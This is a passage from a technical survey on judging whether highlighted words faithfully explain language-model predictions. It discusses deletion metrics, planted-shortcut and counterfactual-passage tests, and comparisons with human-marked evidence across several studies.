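The theorem's practical value therefore depends on $\kappa$ being small and Morgana being about as capable as Merlin. Wäldchen and colleagues can't confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset. They conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to discover a set of features that makes $\kappa$ large, even where one exists.

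They prove that $\kappa$ is never larger than the number of features a selector could choose from one input. This makes short, unbroken spans attractive. A 100-word review has 98 three-word spans, so $\kappa$ is at most 98. A computer can also try all 98, which makes Morgana a perfect opponent and removes the assumption about $\alpha$. The guarantee then depends only on measurable quantities, but it is demanding. If Merlin fails 5% of the time, guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 requires that Morgana fool Arthur on at most about one review in 2,000. If the selector can take any three words instead of a span, there are 161,700 choices, and the limit falls to about one in three million.

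The experiments were on handwritten digits and census records, not on text. In the census experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to accept only men and penalised Merlin for selecting the entry for sex. Without Morgana, Merlin learned to select education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur still discriminated by sex. With Morgana, either Merlin selected the entry for sex despite the penalty, or accuracy fell to 45%, about the level of guessing. The set-up therefore exposed a concealed reason in a case where the researchers knew it was there.

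The experiment left out marital status and relationship (entries such as "husband") because these also reveal a person's sex. If they were included, Merlin could use them to pass on that information. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since the entries are informative. High precision means that a feature predicts the label in the data, not that it justifies the label. In Dai and Goebel's cancer example, a hospital's name would have high precision if most of its patients had cancer.

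### Successors for concepts and language models

Later versions keep the three players but rely less on the bound. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) have the selectors choose from a list of recognisable concepts in an image instead of its pixels, which makes the method workable on larger images. They state that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ can't in general be estimated from data, so they use the theorem to motivate this way of training and don't compute the guarantee for their models.

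*Bounding Hallucinations* (2025) applies the idea to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Parcalabescu, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that during training Merlin supplies a context that supports the correct answer, while Morgana cuts out the relevant evidence. Arthur, the language model, has to answer when given Merlin's context and abstain when given Morgana's.

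Of these methods, *Bounding Hallucinations* comes closest to the way people now use language models. It bounds the information that the context and the answer share. Like the bound for the original classifier, this bound is an average, so a model could meet it and still answer some questions from memory. To find out whether a particular answer depended on a particular passage, someone would still have to remove the passage and ask the question again.

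## Experiments that delete text or plant a known answer

Nobody can yet prove which words determine the predictions of a model as large as BERT, so researchers mostly run the dependence check as an experiment, usually on the token scores from post hoc attribution. One kind of experiment deletes the top-scored text and records how the prediction changes. Another plants the answer, using inputs built so that the researchers already know which words the model relied on, and checks whether those words score highly. Deletion works on any text, but its results are hard to interpret. Planting the answer gives clearer results but limits the test to rather special texts.

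### How the methods score a token

Ablation replaces one token at a time with a filler and records how far the model's score for its answer falls. It needs one run per token, so it is slow for long texts. Like comprehensiveness, it can miss evidence that the text repeats.

Gradient methods use the model's internals. The gradient for each token is a vector of several hundred numbers, which researchers have to reduce to one score, for instance by taking its length, its mean or its dot product with the token's own vector.

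A plain gradient fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose a single number $x$ represents a word, and the output is $2x$ up to a maximum of 1. At $x = 1$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without the word. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a baseline, such as a vector of zeros, to the real input and averages the gradients along the way. Here the gradient is 2 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1 and the method attributes the whole output to the word.

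Attention methods use the network's attention weights as scores. A variant called scaled attention multiplies each weight by its gradient.

LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each shortened text, and fits a linear formula with one weight per word. Suppose a classifier gives "The movie was bad" a 0.95 probability of being negative, "movie bad" 0.90, "The movie was" 0.40 and "movie" 0.42. The weight for "bad" is then about 0.5, and the other words get almost nothing. (LIME also gives more influence to texts that are closer to the original.)

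Different methods can score the same word very differently. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which the name "Eastwood" gets the highest score of any token from gradient length, the lowest from LIME and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier reacted to actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

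### Deleting the top-scored text

Sufficiency measures how well a prediction holds when the classifier sees only the top-scored tokens, and comprehensiveness measures how far it weakens when those tokens are deleted. When DeYoung and colleagues introduced their benchmark, they also scored tokens at random for comparison. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, attention was hardly better than random scores, with 0.037 against 0.034, while LIME reached 0.212. LIME has some advantage in this test because it sets its scores the same way, by deleting words and measuring the prediction.

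Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT classifiers on one set of reviews and tested them on others. They expected the explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar text, but the faithfulness scores often rose. In their version, both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, scaled attention had a sufficiency of 0.32 on other Yelp reviews and 0.45 on single sentences about films.

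Scores for random highlights also rose, from 0.23 to 0.41, so scaled attention's lead over them fell from 0.09 to 0.04. On longer film reviews the lead grew to 0.16, so unfamiliar text doesn't always shrink it. When a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on grocery reviews, random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, against 0.25 for a gradient-based method called DeepLIFT and 0.22 for plain attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading and recommend trusting a method only if it beats random scores, which scaled attention did in every test.

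Deletion scores can also fail to expose a biased method. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on shuffled punctuation marks with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. The attribution methods still systematically favoured certain positions in the text. On a scale where 0 means no preference for any position, plain gradients on BERT scored 0.44 and the other five methods between 0.23 and 0.31. Comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for all six, so it did not show that plain gradients were more biased than the rest. A score near zero is correct here, since no mark had much effect on the prediction, but a user who saw only the highlight would not know that.

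### The trouble with broken text

A prediction may weaken after a deletion because the deleted words were important, or because the damaged text is unlike the sentences in the training data. A classifier's output on a fragment such as "Movie bad" may therefore be poor evidence of how it handled the full sentence. This problem especially affects the sufficiency test, which may reduce a long review to a few scattered words.

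Replacing each deleted word with a filler preserves the length of the text, but the choice of filler affects the result. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares deleting words with replacing them with a mask token on a sentence-pair task. With the mask, one Shapley method's comprehensiveness fell from 0.664 to 0.598, and its sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from 0.260 to 0.383. Methods that alter words in combination, such as LIME, still did better than deleting one word at a time in this comparison. The scores mean little by themselves, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only under identical alterations.

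*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter rule, under which a masking test is valid only if the model saw masked texts in training. Sufficient subset training meets this condition because it runs each training text through the network a second time with the unselected words masked. Ordinary classifiers usually don't meet it. Even those built on BERT, which saw the mask token in its original training, are normally trained on their particular task without it.

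### Keeping the same amount of text

A method can also get a better score just by keeping more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a "soft" version of the two measures, which treats each token's score as a probability. To measure sufficiency, it keeps a token that scores 0.8 in about 80% of trials and replaces its vector with zeros in the rest. To measure comprehensiveness, it keeps the same token in only about 20% of trials.

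Soft sufficiency was meant to be gentler than cutting a text down to its top few words, but it favours methods that give high scores to every word. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21 tokens and had between 0.086 and 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 tokens, beat random scoring, with 0.138.

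Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, $\pi$. It raises all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ tokens is right:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores four words 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.09, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The first keeps 1.24 words on average and the second keeps 2. With $\pi = 0.5$, the first method needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which takes the square root of each score. Its scores then match the second method's exactly, as they should, since both rank the words identically.

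Huang and Chan then varied $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and averaged the results over five datasets. Random scoring now had the worst sufficiency with both language models they tested. On comprehensiveness, two or three of the eight real methods still did worse than random scoring, depending on the model. With one of the models, random scoring beat all eight methods when the task was classifying the sentiment of single sentences.

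Most methods outperformed random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the wrong words highest. Either explanation is a problem for extractive rationales, because a rationale is normally far shorter than half the text. The correction also doesn't solve the problem of broken text, since a sentence with some word vectors set to zero is still unlike natural text.

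### Replacing words with other words

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoids the broken text that deletion leaves. It keeps some words of a sentence unchanged and has a language model fill the gaps, so the classifier always receives a fluent sentence. It makes 20 such sentences for each explanation. Half are meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to change it. The method then fits a linear formula to the classifier's predictions, as LIME does.

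They compared the scores with words that people had marked, using ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. A value of 0.5 is chance.

| Task | LIME | Integrated gradients | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.510 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.540 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM had the best result on each task, but the test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Ordinary LIME ranked the marked words in ungrammatical sentences well below the rest, which is strange because its ranking score would be near 0.5 if broken text only added noise. The test set had only 150 sentences, all of which a BERT classifier had labelled correctly.

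Another reason for caution is that the language model is given the target label, and the method prefers to replace words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. The language model's own associations with negative reviews could therefore influence the explanation of the classifier. This would improve agreement with people whether or not the classifier relied on the same associations.

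Fluent replacement also measures something slightly different from deletion, and neither is a neutral way to remove a word that the sentence needs. If "The movie was bad" becomes "The movie was long", the text has lost a complaint. If it becomes "The movie was wonderful", it has also gained praise, and the prediction will probably change much more.

### Planting a shortcut

On ordinary text, nobody knows how much each word affected the prediction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which studies scores for a model's internal features, points out that a poor result may therefore be due to a bad attribution method or a bad test. It adds a check with a known cause, using sentences that contain exactly one sentiment word and copies without that word. Deleting a positive word should make the output less positive, so a test that can't detect this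 change isn't working.

In the shortcut study, Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers to depend on particular tokens. They took three datasets of reviews and online comments, invented tokens that didn't occur in them, and added 20% more examples in which these tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In a harder version, the token determined the label only if a second special token was present. In a third version, both tokens were always present and their order determined the label.

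They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On new texts with random labels indicated only by the planted tokens, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The planted tokens must therefore have produced the correct labels, and a good attribution method should rank them highest. Precision is the share of the top one or two ranks that planted tokens fill. The table gives the precision for BERT on film reviews.

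| Method | One token | Token with a partner | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token as baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, padding token as baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The simple gradient length did best, although some earlier researchers dismissed it because it doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the label. Integrated gradients went from nearly perfect to poor on the one-token rule when only the baseline changed. These results don't carry over to other networks. On an older recurrent network, gradient times input found the single token every time, and gradient length had only about 0.5 precision on the ordered pairs.

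### The Ankara passage

When a language model is given a document and asked a question about it, the model may take its answer from the document or from what it learned in training, and a highlight might help a reader tell which. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) test this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, using passages that contradict what the model would otherwise answer.

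In their main example, the model has to complete the sentence "Newport County A.F.C. is headquartered in". Without a passage, it answers "Newport". The researchers then supply a passage falsely stating that the football club is headquartered in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good highlight should include that word. They build four scenarios this way.

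| Scenario | What the model receives | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The club is in Ankara | Ankara |
| Irrelevant | A wrestling company is in Santiago | Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | The club is in Ankara; the club is in Calgary | Ankara or Calgary |
| Mixed | A wrestling company is in Santiago; the club is in Ankara | Santiago or Ankara |

They also swap the order of the two passages, to separate the effect of a passage's position from that of its content. The questions come from four datasets. World Capital and CounterFact have contexts of about one sentence, while the conflicting passages in Fakepedia and ConflictQA are 13 to 19 times as long. Judging by the examples, the lengths are in characters, so a "long" context is a paragraph of perhaps a hundred words. The five models are GPT2-XL, two sizes of Pythia and two of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

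Three of the four methods are established ones: ablation, integrated gradients, and the attention weights of an influential part of the network's last layer. The fourth, MechLight, is Sun and colleagues' own adaptation of earlier work on the inside of language models. Each layer of these models has several attention heads, which are separate units that gather information from earlier tokens. MechLight searches every layer for the head that did most to favour the model's answer over its rival. When the model answers "Ankara", the score of head $h$ is

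$$S_h = \text{logit}_h(\text{Ankara}) - \text{logit}_h(\text{Newport})$$

where $\text{logit}_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the model's score for a word. A head that adds 2.0 to "Ankara" and 0.3 to "Newport" scores 1.7. Another that adds 3.0 and 2.9 scores only 0.1, because it barely affects the choice between them. The highlight then consists of the tokens to which the winning head gives the most weight.

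### Three measures of a highlight

In one measure, Sun and colleagues test whether tokens from the right source rank higher. With a single passage, they compare how its tokens rank among the top five highlights when the model used the passage and when it answered from memory. With two passages, they compare the ranks of tokens from the passage the model used with those from the other passage.

The next test measures how well the top five scores predict the source of the answer, as the percentage of uncertainty about the source that they remove. If the model uses the passage in half of the cases, removing 20% of the uncertainty is about as useful as a signal that is right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

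The last measure, for locating the answer, is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the answer token, over the cases in which the model used a passage. If "Ankara" ranks first in one case, second in another and tenth in a third, the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. The table gives the main figures for prediction and location; a dash means Sun and colleagues don't give a single figure.

| Method | Uncertainty removed: passage or memory | Uncertainty removed: which of two passages | Locating the answer, one passage | Locating the answer, two passages |
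|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | – |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | – | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention, last layer | about 9% | – | 0.147 | 0.162 |

The first and third columns show the conflicting scenario. MechLight is the best method overall, though ablation predicts the source slightly better in that scenario, with results that vary a lot between models and datasets. Even MechLight's 24.9% is only about as useful as a signal that is right 78% or 79% of the time.

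MechLight also has an advantage in these experiments that it wouldn't have in ordinary use. It compares the model's answer with a known alternative, and the researchers supply both. In ordinary use, someone would first have to work out what else the model might have answered.

Integrated gradients is nearly as good as MechLight at locating the answer in a single passage, but it barely distinguishes between answers drawn from the passage and answers drawn from memory. A method that always highlighted the city named in the passage would produce the same pattern, because the location measure excludes cases where the model ignored the passage. Sun and colleagues don't test whether integrated gradients behaves this way. If it does, a highlight on "Ankara" would show where that answer appears without showing that the model used it.

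### Longer passages and the order of passages

With a single conflicting passage, MechLight and integrated gradients often ranked the answer among the top three tokens. On ConflictQA, which has long passages, all four methods often failed to rank it in the top ten. Ablation also often failed to do so on Fakepedia when there were two passages. In the irrelevant scenario, however, the methods located the answer slightly better in ConflictQA than in the short contexts, so length isn't the only factor.

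Sun and colleagues also looked at 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model had copied the answer from the passage but none of the top five highlights included it. In about a third of the failures on short contexts, the highlights were on words such as "The" or on punctuation. In about half of those on ConflictQA, they were on names or descriptions near the answer, which may still help a reader who looks at the whole sentence. In about half of the failures on World Capital and ConflictQA, the highlights were on the question, which doesn't help a reader find the source.

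With two long passages, ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, even when the answer came from the earlier one. MechLight and last-layer attention tended to favour the earlier passage. Swapping the passages didn't remove these biases. So if the model took "Ankara" from the earlier passage, ablation might point a reader to the later one, about Calgary.

Sun and colleagues can't tell how much of this comes from the models and how much from the methods. But the methods were explaining the same models, so their opposite preferences can't both correctly show which passage a model used. Kamp and colleagues found a smaller bias of this kind by putting three sentences in all six possible orders. Attributions for BERT tended to favour whichever sentence came last, although each sentence appeared equally often in every position.

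Deletion scores didn't predict success on the planted cases very well, although Sun and colleagues suggest the two are linked. They ran the deletion tests on two models and two datasets. With a single conflicting passage, MechLight came third or last of the four methods on comprehensiveness in every combination of model and dataset, and last-layer attention came first in two.

### From planted cases to ordinary text

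The reliability of a planted-answer test depends on how well the researchers know what the model used. If the model answers "Ankara", they can be fairly confident that it used the passage, because it wouldn't have given that answer otherwise. They can be less sure that "Newport" came from memory. The passage describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales" before it mentions Ankara, so the model may have read the answer there.

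The model also needed words other than "Ankara". The passage mentions both Wales and Turkey, and the model presumably used "headquarters" to choose between them. A method that ranked "headquarters" first would score lower on locating the answer, even though its highlight might be quite accurate. The planted shortcuts have a similar limit, because they test whether a method can find one or two tokens that determine the prediction, while the prediction for a real review may depend on many weak hints.

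Sun and colleagues' questions all have short answers from a single source, and the methods explain only the first token of each answer. The results therefore don't cover long chains of reasoning or summaries that combine several documents. They also may not hold for today's much larger models, or for models trained to follow instructions, which may rely more on the documents they receive.

The biggest limitation is that the passages always contradict the model's memory, whereas most real documents don't. If an ordinary passage correctly places the club in Newport and the model answers "Newport", the answer could have come from the passage, from memory or from both. Deleting the passage wouldn't show which, because the model could still answer from memory even if it had used the passage the first time.

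## Studies of human-marked evidence, and reasons that cannot be marked

Tests that delete text or plant answers compare a rationale with the model's behaviour. Researchers also compare rationales with the words that people marked as grounds for the correct label. This requires only a dataset of marked texts, but the marks are incomplete, because no selection of words from the text can state the reasons for some labels.

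### What annotators mark

Usually an annotator gets a text with its correct label and highlights the words that justify the label. The instructions vary. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, some datasets ask for words essential to the label and others for words that are merely relevant. Some allow single words, while others allow only sentences or whole paragraphs. The annotators who first marked film reviews didn't have to find all the evidence, whereas those who marked comments on Wikipedia edits had to find every personal attack.

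The rules for marking evidence sometimes depend on the label. DeYoung and colleagues describe the rules for e-SNLI, a version of the sentence-pair dataset SNLI with human explanations. If the second sentence follows from the first, annotators must mark at least one word in the first. If the sentences contradict each other, they must mark a word in each. If the pair is neutral, they may only mark words in the second sentence.

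People agree fairly well on which text to mark as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.80 between individual annotators' marks and the majority's on film reviews, and 0.62 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Each annotator's marks count towards that majority, which inflates the scores somewhat.

### A worked overlap score

Suppose a review says "The film looks gorgeous but the plot is a tedious mess and the ending drags". An annotator marks "a tedious mess" and "the ending drags", for a total of six tokens if each word counts as one. A model's rationale is "plot is a tedious mess", which has five tokens, three of them marked by the annotator.

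$$\text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.50, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.50}{0.60 + 0.50} = 0.55$$

DeYoung and colleagues also score whole spans. They divide the number of tokens two spans share by the total number of distinct tokens the two spans cover, and count a match if the result is above 0.5. Here the result is 3/5, so the model's only span matches one of the annotator's two. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the span F1 is 0.67.

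If the model had also included "the" before "plot", the ratio would be 3/6, which is not above 0.5. The extra word would not matter to a reader, but it would lower the span F1 from 0.67 to 0. The token F1 would drop only from 0.55 to 0.50.

A high score shows that the rationale is plausible, but not that the classifier relied on it, because the annotator marked the review without reference to the model. If a classifier called this review negative because it discusses the plot, as negative reviews tend to, the rationale "a tedious mess" would score just as well as if the classifier had relied on "tedious".

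A low score doesn't rule out that the prediction depended on the rationale either. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports results on film reviews for Lei and colleagues' select-then-predict design. The design classified the reviews with an F1 of 92.0 out of 100, but against the annotators' evidence its rationales had a token F1 of 32.2 and a span F1 of 1.2. The predictor received only the selected words, so it can't have used any evidence the annotators marked outside them.

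### Models given only the human-marked words

If human-marked evidence is the standard for judging rationales, it should pass the deletion tests too. Carton, Rathore and Tan tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), using six datasets and four kinds of classifier. The most accurate classifier was RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT. They reversed the sufficiency score so that 1 is best. In five of the six datasets, the human-marked evidence was less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler classifiers. Comprehensiveness with RoBERTa was only between 0.3 and 0.5.

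Annotators caused some of the failures. For the claim "1997 was the year No Way Out was released", the marked evidence left out the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In a comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, which had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001. Other failures were due to the model. One text says that a man "sits" on a couch and then that he is "laying down" on it. The annotator marked both words, but the model didn't predict a contradiction from them without the rest of the text.

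The measure itself can also mislead. For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one", the human-marked evidence was empty and had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the classifier returned "no attack" even when it received no text. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale the score so that an empty rationale gets 0:

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = \frac{\text{sufficiency} - \text{sufficiency of no text}}{1 - \text{sufficiency of no text}}$$

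If no text scores 0.97, a rationale that scores 0.985 gets 0.5, which is a much less impressive number.

They also introduced fidelity curves to show how the marked words work together. They draw the curves by moving a growing random share of the marked words from the rationale back into the rest of the text and recomputing both scores at each step.

| What the marked words are like | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
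|---|---|---|
| Few, and each one informative | falls fast | falls fast |
| Redundant | falls slowly | falls fast |
| Padded with irrelevant words | falls slowly | falls slowly |
| Dependent on each other | falls fast | falls slowly |

If an annotator marks "awful", "dull" and "stale" in a review, removing "stale" from the rationale hardly changes sufficiency, because the other two words still sound negative. But comprehensiveness drops, because "stale" is now part of the remaining text and makes it sound negative too. If the rationale is instead an album title and a release date, removing either one makes it insufficient, but comprehensiveness hardly changes because the removed part gives the model little information by itself.

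The marks for sentiment and personal attacks were largely redundant, while those for tasks that compare two texts, such as a claim and a document, depended more on each other. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, both scores fell fast. Carton and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant words, although under the scheme in their own table it would count as brevity.

These results date from 2020, and the models are old. A follow-up, *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021), measured accuracy instead of probabilities. On true-or-false questions about a passage, a BERT classifier got 68% right with the full text and 74% with only the human-marked sentences. Of the 26% it got wrong with only the marked sentences, it got 27% right with the full text. Using only the marked sentences therefore changed about 7% of all answers from right to wrong and about 13% from wrong to right.

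The marked words' advantage over the full text disappeared once about 40% of them were removed, whereas adding the same number of unmarked words had a much smaller effect.

On e-SNLI, a BERT model that had also trained on the marked words reached almost 100% accuracy with them, which the 2021 study attributes to label leakage. The annotation rules make leakage easy because only neutral pairs have no marks in the first sentence, so a classifier can recognise those pairs from the missing marks alone. A selector can use the same kind of code to pass a label to its predictor, but here people produced the code by following the annotation instructions.

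### Informative marks that don't help

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether sufficient evidence makes a text easier to classify and whether it is useful in training. They used four small language models, including BERT, and six datasets that they divided into 14 tasks. They trained each model once in the ordinary way and once with an added penalty that pushed its attention towards the human-marked words.

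The penalty improved average performance on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. BERT benefited most clearly when detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics, where its F1 rose by a factor of 1.14. The sufficiency of the marks did not reliably predict how much they helped.

For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues found nearly the opposite of what they expected. They used the original form of the score, in which lower is better. On the task where the penalty helped BERT most, the trained model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. For ModernBERT, the gap was only one point. They conclude that the score mostly captures how the unmarked words affect the prediction, and suggest calling it "contextual impact".

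Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. The score is the probability of the correct label given the full text, minus its probability given the marked words alone. It can reach 0.8 only if the full-text probability is at least 0.8, which means the model is right, and −0.8 only if that probability is at most 0.2, which means the model is wrong. The finding is a good reason not to treat sufficiency as a measure of the evidence's quality, but it is weaker support for the idea that better evidence doesn't help.

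Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining several annotators' marks on hateful posts. For all four models, the words that at least one annotator marked were more sufficient than the words that every annotator marked. The words that only some annotators marked apparently carry information, so scoring a model only against unanimous marks would penalise it for including them.

### Medical codes

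Hospitals use standard ICD codes to record a patient's diagnoses and procedures. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had medical professionals mark the evidence for each code in 150 hospital discharge summaries. They marked about 36 spans per summary, compared with 14 in an earlier dataset, whose spans were less than half as long. A model's score would therefore depend heavily on the choice of dataset.

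Li and colleagues compared these marks with the 200 tokens that received the most attention in each of three coding models. The overlap was tiny. The F1 for exact spans was between 0.1 and 0.7 out of 100. For tokens, ignoring their position, it was between 6.5 and 8.8. (Gemini 2 Flash, a general language model prompted to quote the evidence, scored 21.6 and 37.3.)

The choice of 200 tokens probably explains much of why these scores are so low. The experts marked an average of about 13 tokens per code. If the models select 200 for each code, as the method's notation suggests, the highest possible F1 is about 12, even if they include every marked token. In a separate test on the 50 most common codes, Li and colleagues kept 50 tokens, which raises the highest possible F1 to about 41. PLM-ICD, a model built on medical text, scored only 12.2. The models' selections therefore match the experts'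 poorly, but the match is not as close to zero as the first figures suggest.

PLM-ICD seems to have used the words it highlighted. When Li and colleagues kept only its top 200 tokens, which were no more than a sixth of the text, its precision fell by about 10% on the common codes and 25% on the full set.

Training can also improve overlap while making a model worse at its task. Li and colleagues trained a tagger on evidence that Gemini had marked. The tagger's exact-span F1 was 26.5, compared with 4.1 for PLM-ICD on the same data. But its F1 for assigning codes, averaged over codes, was 53.5, compared with 61.1 for PLM-ICD. A hospital that chose between the two by how well their highlights matched the experts' would get the system that was worse at assigning codes.

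### Reasons that no selection of words states

Some poor scores are nobody's fault, because the reason for the label isn't in any of the words.

The clearest example of a reason that cannot be marked is the absence of something. "Makes sense. Have a good one" isn't a personal attack, because nothing in it attacks anyone. An annotator can mark nothing or everything, and either way the reader has to read the whole comment to check the label. In the Wikipedia dataset, annotators marked about 35% of the words in attacks and less than 5% of the words in other comments. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers to ask whether highlighting can explain a label at all before they collect or use such marks.

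Background knowledge also can't be highlighted if the text doesn't state it. One question in a commonsense dataset asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the correct answer is "have fun", not "tasty" or "indigestion". Someone could highlight "with friends", but the reader has to know already that people usually enjoy eating together.

Sometimes all the facts are in the text, but the reason is the relation between them. If "Two women are running" is paired with "Two men are walking", an annotator can mark "women", "running", "men" and "walking", but the marks don't show that "women" conflicts with "men" and "running" with "walking". In an example from Sun's thesis, the highlighted words for a fact-checking claim are "Rodney", "California" and "USA". They don't show that the Rodney in the claim corresponds to the Rodney in the evidence.

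Counting and comparing require an operation on the words, which marking them doesn't show. The 2021 study by Carton and colleagues includes a story in which a girl called Susan calls her five friends to invite them to her party. One can't come, one will be out of town, two aren't sure, and the fifth can come "for sure". If the question were how many friends had promised to come, the answer would be one, and the evidence would be five sentences. Marking all five would show the reader what to count but not the counting itself, while marking only the last would hide the need to count.

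Finally, spans don't state the rule that connects the evidence to the label. In one hospital record, software that links medical terms to codes assigned every mention of "fall" the code for repeated falls, but the official record had the code for a fall on the same level from slipping or tripping. The word "fall" is relevant evidence for both codes. The rule for choosing between them is in the coding manual, so a reader who doesn't know the manual can't tell from the highlighted word which code is right.

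### Linking words and spans in pairs

Highlighting pairs of spans is a partial remedy. For *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023), three annotators linked spans across the two parts of 7,071 inputs from SNLI and FEVER and named each relation. Two spans can have the same meaning or opposite meanings, or one can be more general than the other, as "dinner" is more general than "French dinner". The annotators separately marked spans without a counterpart in the other text. These marks can show one kind of absence, since an unmatched span in the second text may be what the first fails to support.

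Annotators often agreed on the links but not on where the spans should end. For the longer spans in SNLI, 52% of the links were marked by only one annotator if the spans had to be identical. If the spans only had to share a word at each end of the link, 65% were marked by all three. When all three marked identical spans, they nearly always chose the same relation. The rules contributed to this agreement, because annotators saw the correct label and could use "opposite" only if that label was contradiction.

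In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tested whether automatic methods can find such links in a model. They first score every pair of tokens, one from each text, using attention, gradients or Shapley values. An algorithm for finding communities in networks then groups strongly linked tokens, and neighbouring tokens in a group become spans. The score for a pair of spans is an average of its token-pair scores.

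They compared single tokens, token pairs and span pairs with the same number of words in each. The table shows how well the span pairs agreed with the human links for BERT classifiers, measured as average precision in per cent.

| Dataset | Shapley values | Attention | Gradients | Random span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
| FEVER | 19.9 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 19.3 |

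Attention does much better than chance on SNLI, but Shapley values do slightly worse. With the spans split into single words and the links ignored, attention scores 78.3 and random selection scores 77.0, because the sentences are so short that almost any selection includes words from the human links. Most of attention's advantage over chance therefore comes from which words it connects, which an ordinary overlap score would not measure.

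Sun and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first one's outputs with the help of the explanations. Span pairs helped most in nine of 12 combinations of dataset, model and scoring method, by up to 7.9 F1 points over no explanation. That suggests the links carry information a model can use, though human readers may not benefit in the same way. Span pairs were also the most sufficient in seven of the 12 cases, but never the most comprehensive. The algorithm adds neighbouring words to make the phrases readable, and some of those words don't affect the prediction.

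Only the human annotations are labeled with the relation. An automatic link between "women" and "men" could mean that they are opposites or that both are people. Pairs also can't supply the background knowledge in the hamburger question.

### Do spans always fall short?

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue that spans "necessarily fall short" on commonsense questions and inference between sentences. These tasks involve a reasoning step that isn't in the input, so the explanation has to be free text. They accept that selected words can be enough for information extraction, where part of the text reveals the answer.

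One of their examples pairs two sentences. In the first, a child laughs in a swing while a woman stands behind her. In the second, a young mother plays with her daughter. The label is neutral because the woman may not be the child's mother. Highlighting "woman" and "mother" shows where the sentences differ but doesn't explain why the difference matters. Their experiments all concern free-text explanations, so the claim about spans is supported only by examples like this one.

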